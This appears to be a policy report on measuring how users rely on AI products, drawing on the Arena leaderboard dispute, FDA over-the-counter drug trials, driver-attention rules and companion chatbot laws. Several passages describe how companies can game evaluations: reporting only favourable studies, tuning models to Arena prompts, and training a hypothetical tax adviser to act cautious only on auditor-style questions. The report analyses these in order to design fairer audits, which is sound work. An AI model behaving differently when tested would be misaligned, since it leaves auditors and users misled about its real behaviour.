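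Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test multiple variants, with no stated limit, and receive the results privately.

These rules also partly address the Llama 4 problem. A company that offers early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Companies don't have to give this written confirmation for other models.

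New votes are a good way to correct for luck because they come from people whose choices played no part in selecting the model. But they won't correct the score of a model that Meta or anyone else has tuned to please voters, since new voters will probably like it for the same reasons.

### The best of five studies

Suppose 33% of users accept the tax adviser's wrong advice, so the 30% rule should restrict it. The company runs five studies with 200 participants each and reports only the lowest result. Each study has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, and the lowest of five results is on average 1.16 standard errors below the true rate. The company can expect to report about 33 − 1.16 × 3.3, or 29%, which lets the adviser pass even though it is no safer.

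This won't work every time, but it greatly improves the company's chances.

| True rate | Chance that one study passes | Chance that at least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 41% | 93% |
| 33% | 20% | 68% |
| 35% | 8% | 34% |
| 40% | under 1% | about 1% |

Choosing among studies mostly helps products that are slightly over the limit. It also becomes much less effective with larger studies. With 2,000 participants in each study, the lowest of five results would be about 31.8% on average, and the chance that any of them passes would fall to about 1%.

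The auditor could copy Arena's remedy and require a new study of any adviser that passes. The company would again have a 20% chance of passing, so its overall chance would fall from 68% to about 14%. If the five studies had tested different versions of the adviser, the lowest result might partly reflect a safer version, as Arena argues about its own tests. The new study would help show how much of the difference was real.

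### Other ways to improve the number

Selective reporting is the best documented form of gaming on Arena. Singh and colleagues show that Meta tested many variants whose scores never became public, although the researchers could not see those scores or how Meta chose among them.

A company could also choose easier tasks or more skeptical participants. If it replaced a fifth of the tax questions with ones where the wrong answer is absurd, and only 5% of people accepted those answers, the measured rate would fall from 33% to about 27% (0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 5). Recruiting accountants could have a similar effect. The Arena dispute provides no example of a company choosing tasks or participants, because users write their own prompts and the site decides which models they see.

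A company could also add a warning for the trial and remove it afterwards. A banner telling users to check every figure might bring acceptance below 30%, which would be a real improvement if the banner stayed in the product. Llama 4 is a documented case of a broader problem, in which a company is judged on a version it didn't release. An April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let companies choose a system prompt, or standing instructions, for the test of a public model, which could have allowed a similar mismatch. That line is absent from what appears to be the newer policy.

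Finally, a company can train its model to score well on the measure. The customized Maverick is one documented example, and Singh and colleagues produced another in an experiment. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model with the same settings but different shares of Arena data. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Accuracy on the MMLU exam |
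|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objects that this is weak evidence about its leaderboard, because the test used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings closely match Arena's. The experiment shows fairly clearly that a model can learn to do well on Arena's kind of prompt without improving on the exam, but it doesn't show how many points this would add with human voters.

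The tax company could similarly train its adviser to sound hesitant on the kinds of questions that auditors usually ask. Participants in the trial would then reject more of its wrong answers, but users with other questions would accept as many wrong answers as before.

### Preregistration and full reporting

With preregistration, the company files its plan before it collects data. The plan specifies the participants, the questions, the sample size and the version of the product. This stops the company from changing any of them after seeing a bad result. But the company can still choose easy questions in advance, or register five studies and publicize only one.

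Publishing every study would solve the second problem. The company's five studies include 1,000 people in total, and if the auditor combined them, an adviser with a true rate of 33% would have only about a 2% chance of passing. Limiting the number of studies would help much less. Even if the company could run only three, at least one would pass about half the time.

It is hard to know whether a study took place. Arena has a record of every private test because people vote on its site, but Singh and colleagues had to find the tests by collecting matchups and questioning the models. A company that recruits its own participants might leave no such record. The tax authority could refuse to count any study that the company hadn't registered before the first participant began. The company could still run unregistered pilots to find the most favorable questions, then register a study that uses them.

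Full reporting may also discourage useful research. The operators, then called LMArena, argued that testing unreleased models lets the public influence AI development. A company that has to publish every embarrassing result may test fewer early versions, including ones with problems it could have fixed. Allowing private pilots but basing the verdict on a separate trial by the auditor would avoid this, though it would also let the company practice for that trial.

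### Outside recruitment and secret questions

If the auditor recruits the participants, the company can't fill a trial with accountants, but the auditor also has to choose the questions and control the number of attempts. Arena is an outside body and companies don't choose its voters, but it still let them test variants privately.

An outside body can have financial interests too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. If some of its customers are also companies it ranks, Arena has a reason not to upset them. A tax authority could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself and collecting the fee from the company.

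Outside recruitment doesn't guarantee representative or honest participants, either. Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can identify which model wrote an answer and deliberately vote for it. An auditor who invites specific people and checks who they are would be less exposed to such voting than an open website.

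Secret questions make it harder to train for the test, but they don't stay secret for long if the company's own servers answer them. A provider that runs its own model can collect every prompt that Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so one month's prompts can help a provider prepare for the next month's votes. The tax auditor would need to write new questions for every trial or run a copy of the adviser on the auditor's own computers. Even then, the company could train on similar questions.

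Secrecy also makes the auditor harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators that hide some or all of their process. If only the auditor can see the tax questions, nobody else can tell whether they are too easy or unfairly hard. The auditor could publish the questions after each trial and never reuse them. This would cost more, but it would let outsiders check the verdict.

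### Audits of live use

An audit after release can reveal that a company tested a different product from the one it released, as Arena's later test of the released Maverick did for Llama 4. For the tax adviser, an auditor could open ordinary customer accounts and check that they show the same warnings and style of answer as the trial did. The audits have to be repeated, because the company could remove a warning the day after an inspection.

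Measuring what real users do is harder. In June 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals from real sessions, such as whether people download the files a model produces. One of its scores originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and getting things right the first time earned no credit. In September, Arena revised the score to cover every turn it could judge.

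The tax adviser's usage logs could mislead an auditor in a similar way, for instance by showing many corrected mistakes when users would have been better off if the adviser had made no mistakes. The logs also don't include the correct answers. An auditor could check them for sudden changes in behavior and order a new trial, but by then people would already have filed returns with the adviser's help.

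## User trials that decide whether a drug can be sold without a prescription

An auditor who runs a fair trial still needs the authority to act on the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has that authority over medicines. Before a company can sell a prescription drug over the counter, it has to show that ordinary people can use the drug safely and effectively with only the label to guide them. Much of the evidence comes from studies of consumer behavior, and the FDA can refuse approval if it finds them unconvincing.

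### Three kinds of study

A label comprehension study is an open-book test of whether people understand a drug's label, usually with 300 to 600 participants, according to an FDA briefing document on the contraceptive pill Opill (2023). Many questions describe an invented person. In an example from the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), Sally is pregnant and wants to take Drug X. Participants say whether that is okay and explain why, because they could get a yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing.

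A self-selection study tests whether people can tell from a drug's label if they should use it. The interviewer asks, "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends asking about medical history only after this question, because asking about diabetes, for example, would draw attention to a diabetes warning on the label. Researchers then use the history to check whether the participant's answer was right. If a drug is dangerous for a particular group, the company may recruit people from that group without telling them why.

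In an actual-use study, participants take the drug home and use it on their own, often for months.

The tax adviser could be tested in the same three stages. Users might understand a warning that the adviser can be wrong about home offices but not notice that it applies to their own return, or they might notice and still file without checking. The FDA cautions that comprehension data do not predict behavior, so a company that tested only whether users understood its warnings would know little about whether they accept wrong advice.

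### How the FDA sets targets

The company sets its targets before the study, usually in discussion with the FDA, and justifies them by the medical consequences of a mistake. The usual target is 90% for critical messages, such as "do not use if you have or ever had breast cancer", and 85% for correct judgments by a general group of consumers about whether a drug suits them. Less important messages don't need a target.

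The company has to prove success, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach the target. In a study of 477 people, about 93% have to answer correctly to meet a 90% target. For the tax adviser, a 90% target for rejecting wrong advice would limit acceptance to 10%, which is far stricter than the 30% rule.

Most comprehension studies test several critical messages. Opill's tested 14, and the study plan required success on all of them. If a label had a 90% chance of meeting each target and the results were independent, it would have a 23% chance of meeting all 14 (0.9^14). The real chance is probably higher because the same people answer every question, but a regulator that followed such a rule strictly would still often reject a fairly good label.

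FDA regulations require labels that ordinary people are likely to understand, "including individuals of low comprehension". The FDA therefore asks that about a third of participants have limited literacy, defined as reading at or below an eighth-grade level. Companies have to measure literacy with a reading test because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute. In the Opill study, 88% of participants with normal literacy understood that they should use a condom for two days after a late or missed pill, compared with 71% of those with limited literacy. Testing only participants with normal literacy would have made the label look nearly good enough.

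### The Opill decision

Opill contains norgestrel, a hormone that the FDA first approved as a prescription contraceptive in 1973. In June 2022, HRA Pharma applied to sell Opill without a prescription. The pill is unsafe for some people, including those who have had breast cancer, and it works best when taken at the same time every day. Approval therefore depended on whether people who should not take the pill would avoid it, and whether those who used it would take it properly.

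#### Who chose the pill

In the first part of the main trial, 1,772 people read the label and said whether the pill was okay for them to use. The FDA's reviewers classified them as follows.

| | Suitable for the pill | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was okay for them | 1,483 | 67 |
| Did not say so | 197 | 25 |

These four numbers give three different success rates. Overall, 85% of participants judged correctly (1,508 of 1,772). Of those who chose the pill, 96% were suitable for it (1,483 of 1,550). But only 27% of those who should have rejected it did so (25 of 92). This last rate was the main safety measure, and its target was 90%.

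HRA Pharma calculated that rate as 85%. The company disagreed with the FDA about who was unsuitable, and it counted people as having rejected the pill if they said the pill was okay for them but then declined to buy it. The FDA doesn't accept a decision not to buy as evidence of good judgment, because people may decline for other reasons, such as cost.

A separate study recruited 206 women with current or past breast cancer. By the FDA's count, 95% of them correctly said the pill was not okay for them, and the lower end of the interval was 91%, just above the target. However, only 5% of the women had limited literacy. When the reviewers also required the right reason and excluded women who could not have children, the lower end fell to 88%.

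#### Whether people took it properly

In the second part of the main trial, 883 people used the pill for up to 24 weeks. They paid $10 for a one-month pack or $20 for three, and recorded their pill use in an online diary. About half completed the 24 weeks.

| Measure | Target | Company's analysis | Without the over-reporters | Over-reporters counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which people took the pill | 85% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
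| People who took it on at least 85% of days | 85% | 85% | 83% | 59% |
| Pills taken at about the same time as the previous one | 80% | 96% | 95% | 64% |

The second measure missed its target even in the company's own analysis, because the lower end of the interval was 82%. All these figures leave out days with no diary entry. Counting each of those days as a missed pill lowers the company's result for the second measure from 85% to 72%.

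The over-reporters were the 261 participants (30%) who recorded taking more pills than the trial gave them. They accounted for about a third of recorded days of use, so counting all those days as incorrect reduces the 92% in the first row to 62%.

The company later interviewed 76 of these people. Almost half said they had recorded the extra pills by mistake, and 23 said they had obtained additional birth control, usually more packs from the trial site. The company suspected that the worst cases were deliberate, because the trial paid participants for each day they filled in the diary, whether or not they had taken a pill. Participants could keep earning money by reporting pills without buying another pack. The FDA called this explanation speculative, and also worried that some people might have misunderstood the directions.

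Excluding participants who reported taking more pills than they received doesn't solve the problem, because someone who bought six packs and used three could record many pills they never took without exceeding the number received. Among the remaining participants, 39% still recorded more than one pill on at least one day.

A trial of an AI adviser could have the same flaw if it paid users to report whether they had checked the AI's answers. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023), the agency's outside advisers recommended that a future drug trial have people make each diary entry when they take the pill, and not base payment on the number of entries. Some also wanted the company to test the diary before the trial.

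#### Why the FDA approved it

The advisers voted 17–0 in May 2023 that the benefits exceeded the risks. They relied heavily on clinical experience and the need for easier access to contraception. Karen Minerve Murry, deputy director of the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, argued for approval. In *Decisional Memorandum*, Murry (2023) called the unreliable diaries the "most difficult part" of the decision.

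Murry compared Opill with what people would otherwise use. Without the over-reporters, the trial recorded eight pregnancies, a rate of 4.4 per 100 women per year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.8. Murry expected a rate of about 7 or somewhat higher in ordinary use, while the rate for condoms and spermicides is between 14 and 28. More than a third of participants were using no contraception when they joined. Opill would therefore probably prevent many pregnancies even if people took it imperfectly.

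The pregnancy count is stronger evidence than the diaries in one respect, because participants are less likely to misreport a pregnancy than whether they took a pill. But there were only eight pregnancies, and calculating the pregnancy rate still requires the diaries to show how long people used the product.

Murry accepted that a few people with hormone-sensitive cancers would wrongly buy the pill and that some might be harmed. Such cancers are uncommon under age 40, and Murry judged that preventing many unintended pregnancies would outweigh the harm. On July 13, 2023, the FDA (2023) announced that it had approved the first daily contraceptive pill for sale without a prescription in the US.

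#### Whether the targets were binding

The FDA describes its targets as "not automatic 'hard stops'". If a study misses a target, reviewers consider the medical consequences as part of the overall balance of benefit and risk. The two guidance documents are also nonbinding.

The Opill decision followed this approach. The comprehension study missed 7 of its 14 targets. Only 27% of people who should not take the pill rejected it, against a target of 90%, and the adherence data were too unreliable to show whether people would take it daily. A strict tripwire would have blocked the product on these results, but Murry wrote that the company had met the comprehension thresholds for "most endpoints" and did not mention the 27% figure.

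The targets still had some influence. Many people misunderstood what to do after a missed pill, so the FDA's reviewers recommended adding a reminder about condoms to the blister pack, where users would see it every time they took a pill. They also recommended stating on the front of the box that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive. The company agreed to both changes.

The FDA published the targets, the results and its reasons, so outsiders can see where it departed from a target and judge whether it was right. They can't do this with Google DeepMind's unpublished threshold for manipulation or with OpenAI's "safety bar".

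### The refusal of lovastatin

The FDA reached a different decision on lovastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. By December 2007, it had twice refused to let the manufacturer, Merck, sell a low dose without a prescription, and Merck was trying for a third time, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC Switch Application Not Convincing*. KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication* reports that the FDA's preliminary review described the drug as "reasonably safe and effective" if people used it properly. The doubts were about whether people would use it properly.

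Deciding correctly whether to take lovastatin was harder than deciding whether to take a contraceptive. Merck intended it for men aged 45 or older and women aged 55 or older who had moderately high cholesterol and one other risk factor for heart disease. Buyers therefore had to know their cholesterol level from a blood test. In an earlier trial, only 14% of participants initially decided correctly without a doctor's help.

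Merck redesigned the label and tested it on more than 1,400 people in a simulated store. About 72% judged correctly whether the drug suited them, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. In one group of 662 people, 439 correctly decided the drug was not for them and 34 correctly decided it was. If everyone in that group had said no, at least 66% would have been right, so the overall success rate of 72% is poor evidence that the label helped people choose.

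The result looks much worse among the people who decided to buy lovastatin. In *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter*, Wolfe reported that 75% of them were not appropriate candidates, which leaves about 25% who were, compared with 96% of the people who chose Opill. Wolfe worked for the advocacy group Public Citizen and opposed the switch, but took the 75% figure from an analysis by an FDA medical officer.

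Some mistakes would have done more harm than others. About a fifth of would-be buyers had such a low risk of heart disease that there was no evidence the drug would help them. Others already had heart disease and needed closer treatment. Among would-be buyers who had heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke and already took a prescription cholesterol drug, half said they would switch to lovastatin, which was weaker than what most of them were taking. The drug could also harm unborn children, and 29% of the women who thought it suited them were under 55.

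The panel voted 11–2 that the study did not show that consumers could choose correctly, and 10–2, with one abstention, against approval. One supporter argued that many people who needed such drugs weren't getting them, and Opill's supporters later made a similar argument about contraception. Since both drugs had this argument in their favor, the different outcomes probably had more to do with the much lower share of suitable buyers for the earlier drug, and the risk that some would replace a better treatment with a worse one.

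### Sale under an added condition

For a long time, the FDA could allow sale without a prescription only if the label alone was enough to guide consumers. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) also lets a company sell a drug without a prescription if it adds a condition that ensures people choose the drug appropriately, use it appropriately, or both.

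A company might require buyers to complete an online questionnaire that screens out people for whom the drug is unsuitable. For lovastatin, the questionnaire could cover age, cholesterol, pregnancy and other medicines, and do the calculation that many participants got wrong.

But such a condition would have to work very well if most would-be buyers are unsuitable. Suppose 100 people want to buy lovastatin and 75 of them shouldn't. A questionnaire that turns away 60 of those 75 and 3 of the 25 suitable people leaves 22 suitable buyers and 15 unsuitable ones, so about 40% of buyers would still be making a mistake. To get this below 10%, the questionnaire would have to stop at least 73 of the 75. Some people would also lie to get the drug, so the company would need to test the questionnaire on people who want to buy it.

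A pharmacist could do the checking instead. In 2004, the UK allowed pharmacists to sell a similar drug, simvastatin, without a prescription. Wolfe cites a survey in which pharmacists said they needed patients' full clinical information before selling it.

A regulator could apply the same idea to the tax adviser, for instance by letting it recommend a home office deduction only after the user has answered questions about their job and workspace. The auditor would test the adviser with these questions included, and the company could sell the adviser only as long as it kept the questions.

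### Applying the FDA's approach to AI

The FDA's power to refuse matters more than its exact targets, because targets this flexible would be little more than advice without that power. A drug stays prescription-only until the company persuades the FDA otherwise, so weak or confusing evidence usually counts against the company. Most AI products can be released without approval, so a regulator that found the evidence unclear would have to justify intervening.

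Refusal is also less drastic for a drug, because people can still get it with a prescription. The closest equivalent for the tax adviser would be to let accountants use it but not the public. A regulator may be more willing to enforce a target if a product that misses it can stay available in some form.

An AI regulator would also benefit from seeing participants' individual answers. HRA Pharma reported that 93% of participants understood Opill's warning about unexplained bleeding, which met the target. The FDA's reviewers read each participant's answers and put the figure at 86%, below the target. An AI regulator that received only a company's summary could not make such a correction.

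Other parts of the system depend on features that most AI products lack.

Norgestrel is the same drug that the FDA approved in 1973, but the wording of its label kept changing. The actual-use trial tested one version, the main comprehension study tested another, and the company submitted a third. HRA Pharma began meeting with the FDA about the switch to nonprescription sale in 2015, eight years before the agency approved it. An AI company may replace its model several times in a year, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new trial.

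Opill has one defined purpose and one dose, although some participants said they wanted it for other reasons, such as regulating their periods. People use a general chatbot for thousands of purposes, too many for a label to list. A regulator could test one use, such as tax advice, but would learn little about the others.

These trials need a known correct choice for each participant, which a doctor can usually determine from the person's medical history. Even then, HRA Pharma counted 78 people who should have rejected Opill, while the FDA counted 92. The auditor of the tax adviser can avoid most such disputes by planting answers that are clearly wrong. Disputes are much harder to avoid with a companion chatbot, because experts have no agreed standard for how much emotional reliance is too much for a particular person.

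## Driver-attention rules and companion chatbot laws

The FDA assesses a drug before the public can buy it, but some laws respond to how people use a product they already have. A car with steering assistance may have to warn a driver who looks away from the road, and a companion chatbot may have to give a reminder to a user who has been talking to it for hours. These laws have individual triggers, because they change what the product does for one person. A behavioral tripwire like the 30% rule has a product-wide trigger, which combines many people's behavior into one measure and can restrict the product for all of them.

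### UN Regulation 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that can steer and control their own speed but need a driver to keep watching the road. In countries that apply the regulation, manufacturers must meet it to get such a car approved. Its introduction warns that drivers tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less. The regulation therefore requires every system to monitor the driver.

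The monitor counts drivers as disengaged if they take their hands off the wheel, or if their gaze or head turns away from everything relevant to driving. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. The system can start assisting only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the monitor can work.

At speeds above 10 km/h, a driver who keeps looking away must get these responses by the following times at the latest.

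| Time since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take over the steering, or both steering and speed |
| 18 seconds | The system begins to bring the car to a safe stop |

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 140 meters in the five seconds before the first warning is due and 500 meters in 18 seconds. Manufacturers can warn sooner or skip to a later stage.

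Drivers who take their hands off the wheel get more time. The system must ask them to put their hands back within five seconds, or within ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. It must ask again with sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and start stopping the car within ten seconds after that.

If a driver's inattention sets off more than one of these stops in a single drive, the system must stay off until the car is next started. A driver could apparently clear this lockout by turning the car off and on. A milder restriction prevents the system from starting a lane change while it is warning the driver.

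A time limit encourages drivers to look up only often enough to reset the count. A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can reset it, so someone who looked away for 4.8 seconds at a time could spend 96% of the drive looking elsewhere. The drafters anticipated this, so manufacturers have to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road before the count resets. But the regulation's introduction acknowledges that no monitor of this kind can directly assess whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

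An April 2026 proposal would let systems omit requests to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at speeds up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Safety would then depend more on eye tracking.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was on, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings "were insufficient for a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision".

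NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million vehicles on December 12, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla did not agree with the agency's findings. The remedy was a software update with additional controls and alerts to encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention, according to the recall report, as quoted by Advanced Driving Hub.

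In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024) reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) adds that cars with the update had been in at least 20 crashes. When NHTSA's testers covered the driver-monitoring camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

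The test with the covered camera is better evidence against the remedy than the crash count. Without the distance driven before and after the update, 20 crashes among about 2 million cars can't show whether the new alerts made driving safer. But drivers can easily block a camera, and some also trick the sensors that check for hands on the wheel. Extra warnings have little effect on these drivers if the car can't detect their inattention. Under Regulation 171, a system that can't monitor the driver must not start assisting, although one that temporarily loses track of the driver's gaze may continue as long as it stays in its lane.

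The inquiry was still open in May 2024, when NHTSA demanded details of how Tesla had developed the remedy. Fortune (2024) reports that the agency focused on how Tesla had used human behavior to test the remedy. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

NHTSA reached its judgment after two years of crashes, without a preset limit on inattention such as a maximum share of driving time with eyes off the road. Still, the recall is a useful precedent for product-wide rules because NHTSA treated foreseeable misuse as a defect in the car, even though Tesla told drivers to pay attention. A regulator could take the same view of the tax adviser if a third of users accepted its wrong answers despite a notice to check them.

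### Rules for companion chatbots

China published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft required services to assess users' emotions and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), it was unclear whether the draft covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

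Five agencies issued the final version on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The final rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar uses that don't involve such interaction, so they wouldn't cover the tax adviser.

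California's law is *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor approved in October 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that New York has a similar law on AI companions, but with reminders for users of every age.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | Every two hours of continuous use, a reminder about time spent | Every three hours, for users known to be minors, a reminder to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours, for all users, a notice that they aren't talking to a human |
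| Signs of dependence | A pop-up saying that AI generated the content | No trigger | No trigger |
| Signs of crisis | Calming messages for extreme emotions. If a life is in danger or the user faces a major financial loss, intervention and a call or message to a guardian or emergency contact | Referral to a crisis service if a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service if a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm |
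| Enforcer | The internet regulator and other agencies | Anyone a violation injures, through a lawsuit | The state attorney general |
| Penalty | Warnings and suspended registrations, then an order to stop the service and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if people's life or health suffers | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

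Under China's rules for AI companions, two hours of use and signs of dependence are separate triggers. In the full text of the rules, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, but Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists it as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence.

The Chinese rules don't define excessive dependence. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expected national standards to supply the details because it is hard to put numerical thresholds in rules this general. Two weeks after the rules took effect, the deputy director of a Chinese standards institute was still calling for supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Until there is an official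 definition, a company could write one so narrow that hardly any users qualify.

The maximum Chinese fine is about $30,000, which New York's penalty would reach in two days. For a large company, an order to stop the service would be a far greater threat than the fine. If 10,000 people each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $10 million in damages under California's law.

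New York has since gone further for children. On October 28, 2026, the governor signed a law that prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors and for users whose age the company hasn't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and that the law takes effect on January 1, while *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) gives June 2027. Because the law bans chatbot features, the attorney general doesn't have to show that users behaved in any particular way.

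### Restricting one session or the whole product

Individual and product-wide triggers can give opposite results for the same product. Suppose an auditor plants three wrong answers for each of the tax adviser's 1,000 users. One hundred users accept all three, and the other 900 accept 10% of theirs on average. Overall acceptance is 19% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10%), so the adviser passes the 30% rule. An individual trigger that switched off recommendations for anyone who accepted all three would still apply to the 100 users who were misled every time.

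Now suppose every user has a 35% chance of accepting each wrong answer. The adviser fails the 30% rule, but only about 4% of users accept all three (0.35³). The individual trigger would leave the other 96% with an adviser that the product-wide rule restricts.

A law can combine the two by counting how often the individual trigger goes off and restricting the product if the count is too high. None of the laws in the table below does this automatically, though some collect relevant data.

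| Law | What the authority learns about users | Possible action against the product |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Yearly number of stops for inattention | Withdrawal of approval if the manufacturer breaks the rules |
| China's rules | Usage times, handling of crises, complaints | Suspended registrations or an order to stop the service |
| California's SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | A court order after a violation |
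| New York's companion law | No regular report | A court order after a violation |

Regulation 171 provides the best data for a product-wide rule. Manufacturers must report the number of stops and the total distance driven with the system active, so an authority can calculate a rate. For example, 600 stops in 60 million kilometers would be 10 stops per million kilometers. An authority could review a car's approval if the rate exceeded 5, but the regulation contains no such limit.

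A manufacturer could also lower its rate by making its monitor less sensitive. A system that begins a stop after 12 seconds of inattention will probably record more stops than one that waits the full 18, even if their drivers are equally attentive. A fair limit would have to use the same minimum lapse length for every system.

California's data will be harder to use. Companies must report how many crisis referrals they made, but the report can contain only the items listed in the law, which don't include the number of users. A chatbot with 2,000 referrals among 1 million users would look the same as one with 2,000 among 10 million. An increase could also mean that the company has become better at detecting people in crisis, so penalizing high counts might discourage detection.

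China has the clearest process for restricting a service based on users' behavior. Providers must assess their services' safety before launch, after major changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the provider handles crises. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must take measures such as limiting functions or suspending the service. Provincial regulators review the assessments every year and can inspect a provider that hasn't done one properly. App stores must check that providers have done their assessments, and can remove an app that breaks the rules. But the rules don't specify how much dependence counts as a major risk, so every step depends on judgment.

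SB 243 does set one condition for letting a chatbot talk to users at all. The company must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Having the protocol satisfies the condition, regardless of how many users are in crisis. Likewise, a company that shows every required reminder complies with the reminder rule even if every user ignores them.

An earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text includes neither. A separate California law brought back audits in September 2026. It requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and have an independent auditor check their compliance, according to Levy.

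### Enforcement in 2026

The biggest US cases about chatbot dependence in 2026 relied mainly on general consumer protection law. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The complaints allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Arizona's complaint also accuses the company of hiding its use of humanlike design and sycophancy to make users dependent. The states want civil penalties, data deletion and court orders that could halt testing of advanced AI until OpenAI has certain safeguards in place. Texas sued separately, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

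These lawsuits could lead to much broader restrictions than a missed reminder would. However, the states still have to prove their allegations, and general consumer law has no threshold for excessive dependence. A company can't tell beforehand what rate of dependence would lead to a lawsuit, and state courts may disagree about the same product.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, also showed that a company's voluntary restrictions may not survive its sale. Several states had investigated the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, and it later voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse those restrictions.

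### Time spent as a sign of harm

Critics of time-based rules doubt that long use is evidence of harm. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers against regulating time limits and against describing chatbot use as addiction. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, would prefer that companies offer controls that let parents set limits for their children.

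The evidence on loneliness partly supports this criticism. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial may not be causal. A two-hour reminder would have reached few of the people in the French trial, who became lonelier even though the researchers asked for only one personal conversation a day. The Chinese rule also counts only continuous use, so it would never remind someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes four times a day, but it would remind someone who spends one long evening a week writing a story with it.

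Time is a better measure of risk for drivers than for chatbot users because looking away from the road is itself dangerous. If the car ahead brakes during a five-second glance away, the driver can't respond. Two hours of conversation with a chatbot isn't directly linked to injury in this way.

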